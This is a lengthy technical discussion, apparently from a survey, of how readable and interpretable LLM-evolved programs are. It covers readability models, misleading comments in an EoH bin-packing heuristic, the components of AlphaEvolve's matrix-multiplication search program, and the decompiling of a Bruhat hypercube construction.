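*Back to the Future* (Wang and Barr, 2026) models code readability using densities rather than totals. Its ordinary linear regression has eleven features, none of which is the number of lines. Three of the features are operators per line, comparisons per line, and the length of the longest line. Using the operator counts from the table above, c12 has 0.44 operators per line and c14 has 3.4. The longest line has 60 characters in c12 and 84 in c14. Comparisons per line, however, are higher in c12, at 0.4 versus 0.2 in c14.

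Five of the other features use a language model as a measuring instrument. The model reads the code from the beginning and gives each next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. The *surprisal* of a token is

*s* = −log₂ *p*,

where *p* is its probability given everything before it. A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/64 has 6 bits. Wang and Barr compute this separately for different parts of the code. One feature, for example, averages the most surprising fifth of the numbers and text strings, to catch a strange constant in an otherwise ordinary program.

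Readability models can give high scores to code that developers find hard to read. One study gives the example of a well-known short function that finds the day of the week by hiding a table of month offsets in a string of characters. Five developers all gave it the lowest possible rating, but four established models placed it between the 74th and 92nd percentiles for readability. The study's own model scored it as hard to read. That model's scores had a rank correlation of about 0.63 with people's ratings of 1,100 pieces of code, roughly 0.1 higher than the best earlier model.

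These ratings are opinions about how readable code looks, and nobody tested whether the raters had understood it. Surprisal may also be less reliable for evolved programs, because a language model wrote them and another language model may assign low surprisal to each line even where the combination of lines is obscure. Wang and Barr did not set out to test evolved programs, so this is worth checking before anyone relies on surprisal to assess them.

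Repetition can also make a total exaggerate the work of reading. The ten conditions in c12 have the same form, so a reader who has understood two of them can take in the rest as a list of numbers. One of Wang and Barr's features accounts for this by grouping similar assignments, calculations and control structures and counting the groups, so the tenth copy of a pattern adds little or nothing.

Scalabrino and colleagues heard something similar when they interviewed five developers about the method that participants had understood best, which contained many near-identical lines. One developer said that repetition and alignment help the brain ignore code it doesn't need to read. However, he added that although every line passed the same argument, `hoverbar`, the arguments were not aligned in a column, so he had to check that they were all the same. Another developer called the repetition inelegant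 and bad for maintenance, but did not think it made the code harder to understand.

Repetitive code takes less time to understand than its length suggests, provided that the reader checks for exceptions to the pattern. This check is essential in c12, where the scores fall at first and rise later. A reader who assumes that they keep falling will miss the rise, which distinguishes the program from BestFit, and mistake one for the other.

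### Predicting which of two programs is easier

Estimating how understandable a single piece of code is may be the wrong task. In *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2026) instead trained models to predict which of two pieces of code is easier to understand, or whether they are about the same. The data were 150 pieces of Java code from Scalabrino and colleagues' dataset and an older set of readability ratings. They tried ten types of model, including two large language models.

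They compared each model with the better of two trivial strategies, guessing at random and always giving the most common answer. Models that judged one piece of code at a time seldom beat this baseline, and their largest average improvement was 33.4%. Models that compared two pieces beat it in 96.8% of the set-ups, by up to 159.8%, when predicting the combined judgement of many people. Results varied more when the models had to predict which piece one particular developer would find easier, as expected if readers differ so much.

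Comparison suits evolved programs because a search produces many versions that do the same job, and people often have to choose which to keep. The evidence does not quite cover this case. About 12,100 of the 12,540 human judgements were ratings of fragments averaging ten lines, which the original researchers had simplified to remove context and difficult algorithms. The models also compared unrelated pieces of code, whereas two versions from the same search may differ by only a few constants. De Silva and colleagues surveyed 38 practitioners, who favoured such comparisons for reviewing and restructuring code but wanted an explanation with each result.

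### What a length figure tells a reader

For someone who intends to read every line, length sets a loose lower limit on reading time. In Scalabrino and colleagues' experiment, when readers said they had understood a method, three quarters of the readings took less than 164 seconds and the longest took 1,649. That is a tenfold difference, although the longest method was little more than twice the length of the shortest. People can read repetitive code faster than its length suggests, but they may have to reread five lines of dense code many times.

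A low figure gives no assurance that anyone will be able to predict or explain the program. Herrmann and Pallez mention a rule for scheduling parallel tasks that fits on one line:

log₁₀(*r*) · *n* + 870 · log₁₀(*s*),

where *r* is the time a task becomes available, *n* is the number of computers it needs and *s* is its size. A beginner can calculate it, and it allows some intuition, since large tasks get high values. They do not consider it easy to interpret, and nothing about the formula explains the 870.

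Programs are hard to predict and explain mostly because of how their parts affect one another as they run. Brooks, whom Feitelson cites, attributed the difficulty of large systems to the enormous number of states they can be in. A small program like c14 can have this problem too, because its state includes the contents and order of the open bins, which symbol counts leave out. Before reading a program, someone can roughly gauge such interaction by marking every variable that more than one line changes and every place where the result for one item, bin or point depends on another. In c12, the scoring function has no marks, while in c14, two of the four lines below the header do.

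## What names, comments and structure contribute

Experienced programmers rarely give every line of a program equal attention. They recognise familiar fragments and use names, comments and layout to decide which lines need a closer look. These shortcuts work because human programmers usually follow conventions and try to choose names that fit. An automated search is less likely to do either, because its evaluator typically measures only what a program does when it runs.

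### Familiar plans and telltale fragments

In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), Soloway and Ehrlich proposed that expert programmers have two kinds of knowledge beyond the programming language itself. Experts know plans, which are generic program fragments for routine tasks such as keeping a running total, and rules of discourse, which are conventions for combining plans, such as naming a variable for its function. In two experiments, experienced programmers had more trouble with programs that broke these conventions, as we would expect if they normally rely on recognising plans.

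Researchers call a code fragment a beacon when it is so typical of a plan that it reveals the plan. For example, a program that swaps two elements of a list inside nested loops is probably sorting the list. An experienced reader can then treat the whole passage as one unit, "sort the list", and check only the details that vary, such as the direction of the sort. Novices are worse at grouping lines this way, so they must keep more separate pieces in mind.

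Evolved programs contain many plans, because language models learn from code that people wrote. But recognising a plan may not help much. In the twelve-line function for admissible sets, `total` starts at zero and changes on each pass through a loop. Any programmer will recognise a running total, but recognising it doesn't reveal the symmetry that made the function useful. The indices were a better clue, because `p % 4` and `v[p - 4]` both suggest that positions four apart belong together.

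A familiar operation can also appear where its usual purpose doesn't apply. The last step of the bin-packing heuristic c14, `score[1:] -= score[:-1]`, is a standard way to calculate differences between consecutive values. Programmers use it for sequences whose order means something, such as daily temperatures, but the order of the bins has no such meaning in bin packing. A reader who recognises the operation therefore still doesn't know why it is there.

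### When names mislead

Feitelson points out that function names and header comments exist so that people can understand what a function does without reading its code. A reader who trusts a misleading name may therefore never read the code that would show the name is wrong. If an experimenter replaces the names with meaningless ones, readers have to work out what the code does from its syntax.

In 2017, Avidan and Feitelson tested how variable names affect comprehension, using six real functions from utility libraries. Participants saw each function either with its original names or with the names replaced by *a*, *b*, *c* and so on, in order of appearance. For three of the functions, the original names made no significant difference to how long people took to understand the code. Several participants made mistakes, all in the versions with the original names. Feitelson concludes that these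 names were misleading enough to be worse than consecutive letters of the alphabet, although the developers had presumably meant them to help. Six functions are too few to show how often this happens, but they came from published libraries, so misleading names are not confined to careless code.

Some names mislead because they contain an ambiguous abbreviation. Feitelson gives an example from another experiment, in which an array of whole numbers was named `str`. Most programmers would read this as a string of text, and the code even took its length, as one would with a string. The name was short for "start", because the array held the starting values.

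Feitelson also criticises one of Soloway and Ehrlich's tests. Participants had to fill in a missing `<` or `>` in a program that found either the largest or the smallest of a set of numbers. In the version that found the smallest, the variable holding the result was named `max`, and the only clue to the program's real purpose was that this variable started at a large number instead of 0. Soloway and Ehrlich intended to test what happens when a name does not reflect a variable's function, but Feitelson argues that this name contradicted the function. Participants who answered incorrectly may have understood the code reasonably well and trusted the more prominent of two conflicting clues.

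Experiments on names seldom test whether a reader can then change the program. Oliveira and colleagues reviewed 54 studies, of which 40 asked people for information about a program and only 15 asked them to do something with it.

### A heuristic with a comment on almost every line

In older genetic programming, people supplied a fixed set of operations and the search combined them. The resulting programs had few names beyond those in the set and usually no comments, so they contained little that a reader could mistake for an explanation. Language models, in contrast, supply fluent names and comments even when nobody asks for them.

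*Evolution of Heuristics* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) introduced EoH, a system that goes further and evolves a plain-language description along with each program. The language model first describes a new heuristic in one sentence and then writes the code. The prompt for the next heuristic includes the descriptions and code of earlier ones. A search with about 2,000 model calls produced the following heuristic for online bin packing. As with c12 and c14, the item goes into the bin with the highest score. The function takes `item`, the item's size, and `bins`, the space left in each bin that has room. It calculates the scores in eight steps, each with a name and a comment.

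| Name | Comment | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| `diff` | "remaining capacity" | Space left in the bin, minus the item's size |
| `exp` | "exponent term" | *e* to the power of `diff` |
| `sqrt` | "square root term" | Square root of `diff` |
| `ulti` | "utilization term" | 1 minus the ratio of `diff` to the space left |
| `comb` | "combination of utilization and square root" | Product of `ulti` and `sqrt` |
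| `adjust` | "hybrid adjustment term to penalize large bins" | `comb` plus 0.8 if `diff` is more than three times the item's size, otherwise `comb` plus 0.3 |
| `hybrid_exp` | "hybrid score based on exponent term" | Space left, divided by the product of `exp` and `exp` + 0.7 |
| `scores` | "sum of hybrid score and adjustment" | `hybrid_exp` plus `adjust` |

Liu and colleagues tested the heuristic on 15 groups of lists with different lengths and bin capacities, all with item sizes from a Weibull distribution. On average it used 1.18% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 4.13% for BestFit and 2.23% for c14.

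Every step of the heuristic has a comment, but most of the comments only repeat the calculation, and some are wrong or confusing. The comment "remaining capacity" refers to the space left after adding the item, although `bins` is also a remaining capacity. The "utilization term" is the item's size divided by the space left in the bin, which is not what utilization usually means. Because the code looks well explained at first, a reader could easily come away thinking that the heuristic balances utilization against a penalty for large bins.

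If a bin of capacity 100 has 50 units left and an item of size 40 arrives, `ulti` is 40/50 = 0.8. Most people would expect the bin's utilization to be 0.9, because the item would leave it 90% full.

The comment about a penalty is more seriously wrong. All the bins have the same capacity, so "large" can only mean having a lot of space left. Since the highest score wins, adding 0.8 instead of 0.3 favours those bins. The division by `bins` in the definition of `ulti` does lower their scores, but the condition in `adjust` raises them.

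This can change which bin the heuristic chooses. Suppose an item of size 20 arrives, and the only open bin has 40 units left. That bin scores 2.54 and an empty bin scores 2.59, so the heuristic opens a new one. If `adjust` added 0.3 in both cases, the empty bin would score 2.09 and the item would go into the open bin. A reader who believed the comment would predict the wrong choice, much like the participants who trusted the name `max`.

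### Reading the formula without its names

It is easier to see what the heuristic does after removing its intermediate names. Write *s* for the size of the item, *b* for the space left in a bin, and *g* = *b* − *s* for the gap that the item would leave. The score is then

*b* / ((*e*^*g* + 0.7) · *e*^*g*) + (*s* / *b*) · √*g* + *k*,

where *k* is 0.8 if the gap is more than three times the size of the item and 0.3 otherwise. Only the difference between these two numbers matters, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged. Herrmann and Pallez accordingly replace them with a single bonus of 0.5 in their version of the formula.

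The exponential part is large when the gap is 0 or 1 and close to zero when the gap is 3 or more. The square-root part is zero for a perfect fit. Since *b* = *s* + *g*, it equals *s*√*g* / (*s* + *g*), which rises until the gap equals the item's size and then falls slowly. For an item of size 40 and bins of capacity 100, the scores are as follows.

| Space left | Gap | Exponential part | Square-root part | *k* | Score |
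|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 23.53 | 0.00 | 0.3 | 23.83 |
| 41 | 1 | 4.41 | 0.98 | 0.3 | 5.69 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.00 | 2.53 | 0.3 | 2.83 |
| 60 | 20 | 0.00 | 2.98 | 0.3 | 3.28 |
| 80 | 40 | 0.00 | 3.16 | 0.3 | 3.46 |
| 100 (empty) | 60 | 0.00 | 3.10 | 0.3 | 3.40 |

The heuristic puts the item into an open bin only if the gap would be 0, 1, or at least 27. If the only open bins have 50 and 60 units left, it opens a new one. This is the same principle as in c12 and c14, and none of the comments mentions it.

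The algebra lets a reader predict single decisions but does not fully explain them. The lower limit for an acceptable larger gap rises with the item's size, from 13 for an item of size 30 to 27 for one of size 40. An item of size 50 goes into a new bin unless it leaves a gap of 0 or 1. But whether a gap can be filled depends on later items, and the current item's size gives no information about them. There is no obvious reason for the limit to rise so steeply, or for the bonus to start at exactly three times the item's size.

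Herrmann and Pallez judged that nobody could have predicted this heuristic's success from its code. This is the opinion of two experts, which they did not test in an experiment with readers. They could, however, compare the heuristic with their own two-threshold rule, which used on average 0.15% fewer bins than the EoH heuristic on the Weibull distribution, and they could explain in two sentences why their rule works.

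### Describing an operation or giving a reason

The names in the EoH heuristic describe operations. `sqrt` is a square root, and `comb` is a combination of two other quantities. Such names can help a reader follow the calculation, and they make the program more readable at the first level of understanding. Someone can write a comment like "square root term" from the `sqrt` line alone, without knowing anything about bins.

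The reason for a line of code has to refer to something outside that line. For example, this comment would give a reason in c12: "Avoid gaps of 8 to 20, because the smallest item has size 20 and these gaps would rarely or never be filled." A reader could then predict that the limits should change if the smallest item had size 10, and test that prediction. The comment "to penalize large bins" states a purpose but doesn't explain why large bins should be penalized, and the code does the opposite.

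This difference explains why the number of comments mattered so little in the three bin-packing programs. The c12 code has no informative comments and hardly any names besides `item` and `bins`, yet Herrmann and Pallez found it the easiest to interpret. The EoH heuristic has eight comments but was harder to interpret. A reader can relate the thresholds in c12 to the sizes of the items, but the 0.7 in `hybrid_exp` doesn't correspond to anything obvious.

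EoH's separate description does not fill the gap. According to the description, the heuristic uses a weighted average of several components, with parameter settings chosen to minimize the number of bins. But the code multiplies and adds the components rather than averaging them, and the phrase about minimizing bins only repeats the goal stated in the prompt.

This may be partly because the model writes the description before the code, so the description is closer to a plan than to a report on the finished program. EoH tests the code on bin-packing problems but does not check whether the code matches the description. The prompt also asks the model not to give additional explanations.

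The descriptions help the search. Liu and colleagues compared EoH with a version that kept only code, running each three times on lists of 5,000 items. The best heuristics found with descriptions used on average 0.66% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 2.57% more for those found without them. Three runs are not many, but the worst run with descriptions (0.68%) was better than the best run without them (1.25%). A description can therefore give the language model useful ideas even if it doesn't describe the program accurately.

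### How comments outlast the code they describe

A comment can also be accurate at first and become false during the search. Suppose that the last line of the printer rule had a comment:

```python
    # hold back long documents
    return score if pages < 10 else score - 2
```

A later edit changes `- 2` to `+ 1`, and the new version does better on the evaluator's records. The rule now moves long documents forward, so the unchanged comment is false. Because the evaluator only runs the code, the false comment doesn't lower the program's score.

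AlphaEvolve's edits can easily leave a comment out of date, because a replacement changes only the text it matches. If the model replaces only the last line, the comment above it stays in the file. EoH has the model rewrite the whole function, but the prompt includes the earlier code, so the model can copy a comment while changing the number beneath it. One of EoH's five prompt types asks for different parameter settings. Edits that change only numbers, the most common kind in EvoTrace, are the most likely to reverse the effect of a line without making its wording look out of place.

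Liu and colleagues do not trace the history of the comment about penalizing large bins. It may have come from an earlier heuristic that did penalize them, or it may have been wrong from the start. The origin of `coeff`, the variable that stays at 0 in one of FunSearch's functions for admissible sets, is also unclear. It may once have had another value, or the model may have included it because formulas often have a coefficient there.

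If the search kept its earlier programs, a reader can find the version where a comment first appeared and check whether it was true then. If it was, the later versions show which edit made it false. Without these records, the reader has to test the comment against the code. In the EoH heuristic, this takes two calculations, one for a bin just below the threshold and one for a bin just above it. Another useful check is to replace the names with single letters, as Avidan and Feitelson did. If the reader's explanation no longer makes sense without the words "penalize" and "utilization", it probably came from those words and not from the code.

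Outdated comments may affect the search as well as the reader. The language model's input includes them when it writes the next version, and a false comment could lead it to "correct" working code or build on an idea the program no longer uses.

### Is model-written code harder to read than human-written code?

On standard measures, code written by language models is about as readable as code written by people, although a few evolved heuristics contain misleading comments.

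*Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written and model-written Python functions on 2,735 tasks. For 1,000 of the tasks, the human-written version came from open-source projects. For the other 1,735, it was the most popular solution to a problem on LeetCode, a programming practice website. All the human-written code dated from before 2022, so language models were unlikely to have written it. Five recent models did the same tasks: GPT-5, Claude-4.6, DeepSeek-v4, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5.

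A separate statistical model scored the readability of each function from its wording, layout and other features. The model-written version scored higher than the human-written one in 57.5% of comparisons for the open-source tasks and 51.2% for LeetCode. The overall difference was statistically significant but small. Results also varied between models, and on LeetCode, GPT-5's version scored higher than the human one in only 41.8% of cases.

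A scoring model rated most of these functions without any human judgment. Ye and colleagues had built the model from 360 pieces of code that experts had rated, and in tests it matched the experts' labels at most 77.5% of the time. Its scores depend partly on layout, so tidy formatting may have raised the language models' scores.

Human-written and model-written code also had different faults, despite similar overall scores. For 1,000 of the tasks, Ye and colleagues compared the human version with the most readable model-written one, and two of them examined the lower-scoring version in each pair. The most common problem in the human-written code was a lack of necessary comments, followed by inconsistent style. In the model-written code, it was excessive complexity, followed by comments that repeated what was already clear. The human-written functions had 60 cases of missing comments and 3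 of redundant ones, compared with 10 and 24 in the model-written functions.

They also found three problems in the model-written code that were not on their original list. Some functions used an unfamiliar library with no explanation of what it was for. Some had several variables with the same purpose, so a reader had to trace a value through more names than necessary. Others had blank lines that did not separate anything. The intermediate names in the EoH heuristic also give the reader more names to trace, though each holds a different value.

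Two other comparisons broadly agree. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024) had developers rate AI-generated code and found that they tended to consider it readable if it was meaningful, concise and in line with style guidelines. Automatic readability models tended to give similar ratings. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) used SonarQube on Python solutions at three levels of difficulty. SonarQube checks code for likely faults but does not measure whether people can understand it. The model-written code had fewer bugs overall and needed less effort to fix. On the hardest problems, which came from programming competitions, it sometimes had structural faults that the human-written solutions did not.

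De Silva and colleagues distinguish readability, which mainly concerns how easily a person can process a program's text, from comprehensibility, which also requires a mental model of the program's behaviour. The comparisons of model-written and human-written code measure only readability.

The comparisons also cover ordinary programming tasks with fairly short solutions. Ye and colleagues limited the human-written functions to 5 to 100 lines, and each language model wrote its answer in one attempt. An evolved program has been edited many times, and the search may have kept a line only because it raised the score. Its comments are therefore probably less reliable than those in code a model has just written from scratch, although the formatting may look equally good.

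People who set up a search can influence readability to some extent through the prompt. Ye and colleagues tested 16 variants of the prompt for each of 328 tasks, all with Claude-4.6. Adding a description of the desired style, or a list of things to avoid, to a minimal prompt significantly improved readability scores. Removing the function's signature (its name and inputs) from an otherwise complete prompt also made a significant difference. But the contents of the prompt explained less than 30% of the variation in scores.

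In FunSearch and EoH, people write the function signature, so they choose the names that appear in every version. Calling the second input of a bin-packing heuristic `space_left` instead of `bins` would remove one source of confusion from every program in the search. A prompt could also ask for the reason behind each constant, but those reasons would need to be tested like any other comment.

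## Reading programs of hundreds of lines: AlphaEvolve

Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications. For 56 years nobody found a reusable method of the same kind that needed fewer for real or complex numbers. In 2025 a search program evolved by AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 for complex numbers. Novikov and colleagues print the changes that turned the seed program into the search program. This is probably the best-known evolved code of its length, and readers can go through it line by line.

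A method with *R* multiplications consists of *R* products. Each multiplies a weighted sum of entries of one matrix by a weighted sum of entries of the other, and every entry of the answer is a weighted sum of the products. For 4×4 matrices, the method is correct if

Σᵣ *u*ᵣ(*i*) · *v*ᵣ(*j*) · *w*ᵣ(*k*) = *T*(*i*, *j*, *k*)

for all *i*, *j* and *k* from 1 to 16. Here *u*, *v* and *w* are the coefficients of the method. *T* is 1 if the product of entry *i* of one matrix and entry *j* of the other belongs in entry *k* of the answer, and 0 otherwise. With 48 products, this gives 4,096 equations in 2,304 unknown coefficients.

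The seed program sets the coefficients to random numbers, measures how far the equations are from holding (the loss), and repeatedly adjusts the coefficients to reduce the loss. The evaluator then rounds the coefficients to whole or half numbers so it can check the equations exactly.

### Ten readable additions

The 15 rounds of changes add ten components to this program:

| Addition | What the added lines do, taken alone |
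|---|---|
| Weight decay | Shrink every coefficient slightly at each step |
| Smaller start | Multiply the random starting coefficients by 0.2 |
| "Gradient noise" | Add small random numbers to the coefficients |
| Fading noise | Add random numbers that get smaller as training goes on |
| Cyclic clipping | Pull in coefficients beyond a limit that falls and rises every 2,000 steps |
| Target noise | Add small random numbers to *T* before measuring the error |
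| Random replacement | Replace coefficients with random values, with a certain probability |
| Rounding loss | Penalize coefficients for their distance from whole and half numbers, more and more as training goes on |
| Rounding cycle | Weaken that penalty during each quarter of training |
| Large-value penalty | Penalize the squares of the coefficients |

The number of settings that the program tunes also rises from 2 to 13. Most of the additions are common in neural network training, and a programmer who knows the field can paraphrase each in a sentence. The program is therefore readable, but it is much harder to say what the additions do together.

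### What the additions do together

The new code changes the scale of the starting values in two places. Near the top of the file, it multiplies the scale by 0.2. About 200 lines further down, the program now draws the scale from the range 0.1–1.0 instead of 0.2–1.5. Together, these changes make the actual scale 0.02–0.2, so the largest new value equals the smallest old one. A reader who sees only one of the two changes will get the scale wrong. The comments don't help, because one is advice to use a smaller scale and the next is advice to use a slightly larger one.

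The random replacement is more deceptive. Shortened and with some names changed, the code looks like this:

```python
rec = to_tensor(factors)

def hallucinate(x, key):
    mask = bernoulli(key, p=prob)
    noise = scale * normal(key, x.shape)
    return where(mask, noise, x)

factors = [hallucinate(x, key) for x in factors]
```

If `prob` is a single number, this code replaces either every coefficient or none, although a comment describes it as "randomly replacing values", which suggests that a few coefficients change. The call to `bernoulli` doesn't specify a shape, so JAX, the numerical library that the program uses, makes a single yes-or-no draw for each array of coefficients. The draw is the same for every array because they all use the same key.

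The replacement also comes after the line that computes `rec`, from which the program measures its main error. Only the rounding loss and the large-value penalty use the replaced values, which no longer depend on the real coefficients. The replacement therefore switches off both penalties in a random share of the steps, up to 20%, and the setting `scale` has no influence on the training. Setting `scale` to 0 would test this prediction.

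The rounding loss does not work as described either. According to its comment, it encourages coefficients to be whole numbers or multiples of 1/2. The code sums the distance to the nearest whole number and a distance to the nearest multiple of 1/2. For the second distance, it takes the smaller of the distances for the real and imaginary parts.

| Coefficient | Half-number term | Whole-number term | Sum |
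|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 + 0.4*i* | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 + 0.5*i* | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

A real coefficient has an imaginary part of 0, so its half-number term is always 0. The remaining term is greatest at 1/2, so the penalty pushes coefficients away from the half numbers it is meant to favour. This may have done no harm. Novikov and colleagues had asked in the prompt for nearly whole-numbered solutions, which is probably why the component exists.

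Two schedules set the strength of the penalty. The first raises it steadily from 0 to a final value. The second multiplies it by a factor that falls from 1 to a setting called `half_int_start` over each quarter of the training. Despite its name, `half_int_start` is the factor's value at the end of each quarter. If the final value and `half_int_start` are both 0.1, the strength is 0.075 at the start of the last quarter and 0.01 at the end, just before the evaluator rounds the coefficients. If `half_int_start` is 1, the second schedule has no effect.

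The effect of the clipping depends on the number of training steps, which is set outside the changed code. The limit is lowest in the middle of each cycle, where it is always 0.5 or less, so it reduces even a coefficient whose correct value is 1. Training for 16,000 steps ends with the limit at its highest, but training for 15,000 ends with it at its lowest, which would spoil a finished solution unless the program had saved it earlier.

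A reader who understood all of the code still couldn't tell which components were active in a successful run. Six of the new settings have ranges that begin at 0, and a value of 0 turns off the component that the setting controls. The code gives only the ranges, so the reader would also need the 13 values from that run.

### Reading everything or only what seems relevant

The evolved file has at least 272 lines. In *Mental Models and Software Maintenance*, David Littman, Jeannine Pinto and colleagues (1987) studied how professional programmers modified a program of similar length, a 250-line personnel database written in Fortran. Some programmers traced the flow of data and control through the whole program before changing anything, and they made the modification successfully. Others read only the parts they thought they needed, and they failed.

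Littman and colleagues explained the difference by saying that the programmers who read as needed did not learn how the parts interact when the program runs. The same would probably happen with the matrix multiplication program. A programmer asked to make the random replacement stronger might well raise `scale`, which would have no effect.

The study had only ten participants, who chose their own strategies, so the more careful readers may also have been better programmers. A person had written the program, so its parts presumably had a purpose. Someone who traces an evolved program from end to end must also trace code that has no effect, and cannot know in advance which code that is.

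### Removing parts to see which matter

A reader can see what a component does to the coefficients but can rarely tell whether it helps to find a better method. Finding out requires removing the component and running the program again. Novikov and colleagues ran such tests on AlphaEvolve itself, for example by removing the context from its prompts, but they report none on the evolved program. Each change survived because the program containing it scored well at the time. The EvoTrace records show that a change can survive this way even if the finished program doesn't need it.

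Removing components one at a time is not enough, because several of them do similar jobs. Weight decay, the smaller start, the clipping and the large-value penalty all keep the coefficients small. Suppose that the full program finds a good method from 50% of its random starting points. Without weight decay it succeeds 48% of the time, and without the large-value penalty also 48%. Both look useless. But without either, it might succeed only 20% of the time, because each had been making up for the absence of the other. Write *S* for the success rate and a subscript for what is missing. The interaction between components *a* and *b* is then

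*I* = *S* − *S*ₐ − *S*ᵦ + *S*ₐᵦ,

which is 0 if their effects simply add up. In this example it is 0.50 − 0.48 − 0.48 + 0.20 = −0.26.

With ten components, a reader has to test 56 versions: the full program, 10 with one component missing and 45 with two missing. Testing every combination would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. Each version also needs many random starts. A drop from 50% to 30% could easily be chance with 20 starts per version but would be fairly clear with 100, which would require 5,600 training runs for the 56 versions.

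This takes a lot of computing for one program, but much less than the search, in which AlphaEvolve typically evaluates thousands of programs. A reader who already knows roughly what the components do can save work by sorting them into four groups: the four that keep coefficients small, the three that add noise, the two that concern rounding, and the random replacement. Then 16 versions cover every combination of the groups.

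The program's settings were tuned with all the components present, so removing one may hurt performance only until someone retunes the rest. Also, with 55 comparisons against the full program, we should expect two or three to look significant at the usual 5% level even if none of the components affects performance.

### Search programs and constructor programs

Nobody has to understand the matrix multiplication program to trust the method it found. A computer can check the 4,096 equations almost instantly, and a mistake in the rounding loss can't make a correct method wrong. The same is true of other results from search programs. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found 593 equal spheres that all touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. Checking the distance between the spheres in each of the 175,528 pairs is enough to verify this.

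In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and distinguished two ways of using it. In *search mode*, it evolves programs that search for a good object within a fixed time. Calling a language model is slow and expensive compared with testing one candidate, but a single call can produce a search program that tests millions. Each new program starts from the best object found so far, so the final object often comes from a chain of programs, some good at large early improvements and others at fine adjustments. A reader who understood only the last program would therefore know only how the search ended.

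Georgiev and colleagues used search mode when they did not need an interpretable result, and they say that the evolved programs are not easy to interpret. Terence Tao, one of the four researchers, still learned from the output without having to read the program as an explanation. In search mode, AlphaEvolve found constructions for the arithmetic Kakeya problem, which concerns sums and differences of numbers, and these inspired him to write a separate paper.

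In *generalizer mode*, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that has to solve the problem for any size *n*, and the evaluator scores it over a range of sizes. Such a program is usually a constructor. Its code may contain the idea behind the solutions, because a rule that works for every size has to express what they have in common. One such program, for the Nikodym problem about sets of points and lines, led to another paper by Tao.

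The related finite-field Kakeya problem is to find a small set that contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a general construction. Georgiev and colleagues gave its program to Deep Think, another Google AI system, which derived a proof that the construction works and a formula for its size. A third system, AlphaProof, then turned the proof into a form that a computer can check. The program is therefore correct for all the sizes the proof covers, but a person would have to read the proof to understand why.

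Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, say that the incremental records set by systems like FunSearch are typically difficult to interpret. Their example is FunSearch's cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. The FunSearch team described its structure, but there is still no satisfying explanation of why it is so large, and Ellenberg and colleagues think there may not be one.

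The code matters most when it is itself the answer, as in a search for a bijection, a rule that pairs the members of two sets one to one. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined whether OpenEvolve could find new bijections.

### Decompiling the hypercube program

Ellenberg and colleagues had more success with a problem about permutations, the possible orders of *n* items. One permutation lies below another in the *Bruhat order* if swapping two items at a time can turn the first into the second, with each swap increasing the number of pairs out of order. The permutations between a bottom one and a top one sometimes form a *hypercube* of dimension *d*. In a hypercube, each permutation corresponds to a different set of answers to *d* independent yes-or-no questions, and moving up means changing answers from no to yes. The mathematicians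 wanted to know how large *d* can be.

They searched for pairs of permutations with a large *d-invariant*, a number that is quick to compute and equals *d* when there is a hypercube. The best general construction they knew gave 2*n* − 4 for even *n* and 2*n* − 5 for odd *n*.

The mathematicians began with FunSearch and asked it to keep the code short. Within half an hour it found programs of a few lines that nearly matched this. One of them, evolved for *n* = 11, started a list at `n//3` (*n* divided by 3, rounded down) and did badly for *n* = 13. A further search changed this to `n//4`, which did well for 13. The list started at 3 in both successful cases, since `n//3` is 3 when *n* = 11 and `n//4` is 3 when *n* = 13. The mathematicians tried other values by hand and found that starting at 3 was always best, which gave them a program that produced 2*n* − 5 for every *n*. The program also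 returned a third permutation that the evaluator ignored, but this was easy to spot in such short code.

AlphaEvolve's prompt asked for a general construction but not for short code. The evaluator averaged the *d*-invariants for all *n* from 10 to 50. After several hours, the results still grew roughly like 2*n*. After a night, one program was doing much better, and its advantage increased with *n*.

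Ellenberg and colleagues call this program "rather long" and give no line count, though they have published the code. They report it contains much more useless code than the FunSearch programs. They believe one routine, simulated annealing (a form of random search), almost never runs. Another part searches a large class of recursive constructions and always picks the same one.

Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, recalls that he and his colleagues had a program that worked without knowing why, and had to "decompile" it into something with human meaning. This took several days. The numbers gave them a clue. If *α*(*n*) is the *d*-invariant that the program achieves, then *α*(2*n*) appeared to equal 2*α*(*n*) + *n*. For *n* = 2ᵐ this gives *m* · 2ᵐ⁻¹, which soon overtakes the older construction:

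| *n* | Older construction | AlphaEvolve's construction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 16 | 28 | 32 |
| 32 | 60 | 80 |
| 1,024 | 2,044 | 5,120 |

They inspected the code and found that only a small part of it produced the result, and that this part had a simple description when *n* is a power of 2. The bottom permutation comes from numbering the positions from 0, writing each number in binary and reversing the digits. With eight items, position 3 is 011, which becomes 110, or 6, and the full permutation is 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7. The top permutation comes from the same steps, followed by changing every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0.

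They then worked out which permutations lie in between. A permutation of eight items can be drawn as an 8×8 grid with one dot in each row and column, and the grid can be divided into rectangles of either 2×4 or 4×2 cells. A permutation belongs to the hypercube if and only if every rectangle contains one dot in both divisions. Two neighbouring rectangles that together form a block of twice the size contain two dots, which either rise or fall from left to right. There are 12 such blocks, and each of the 12 yes-or-no questions is whether the dots in one block rise. Reversing the two dots in one block changes no other answer. The argument works whenever the number of items is a power of 2, and no hypercube can have more than about twice this dimension.

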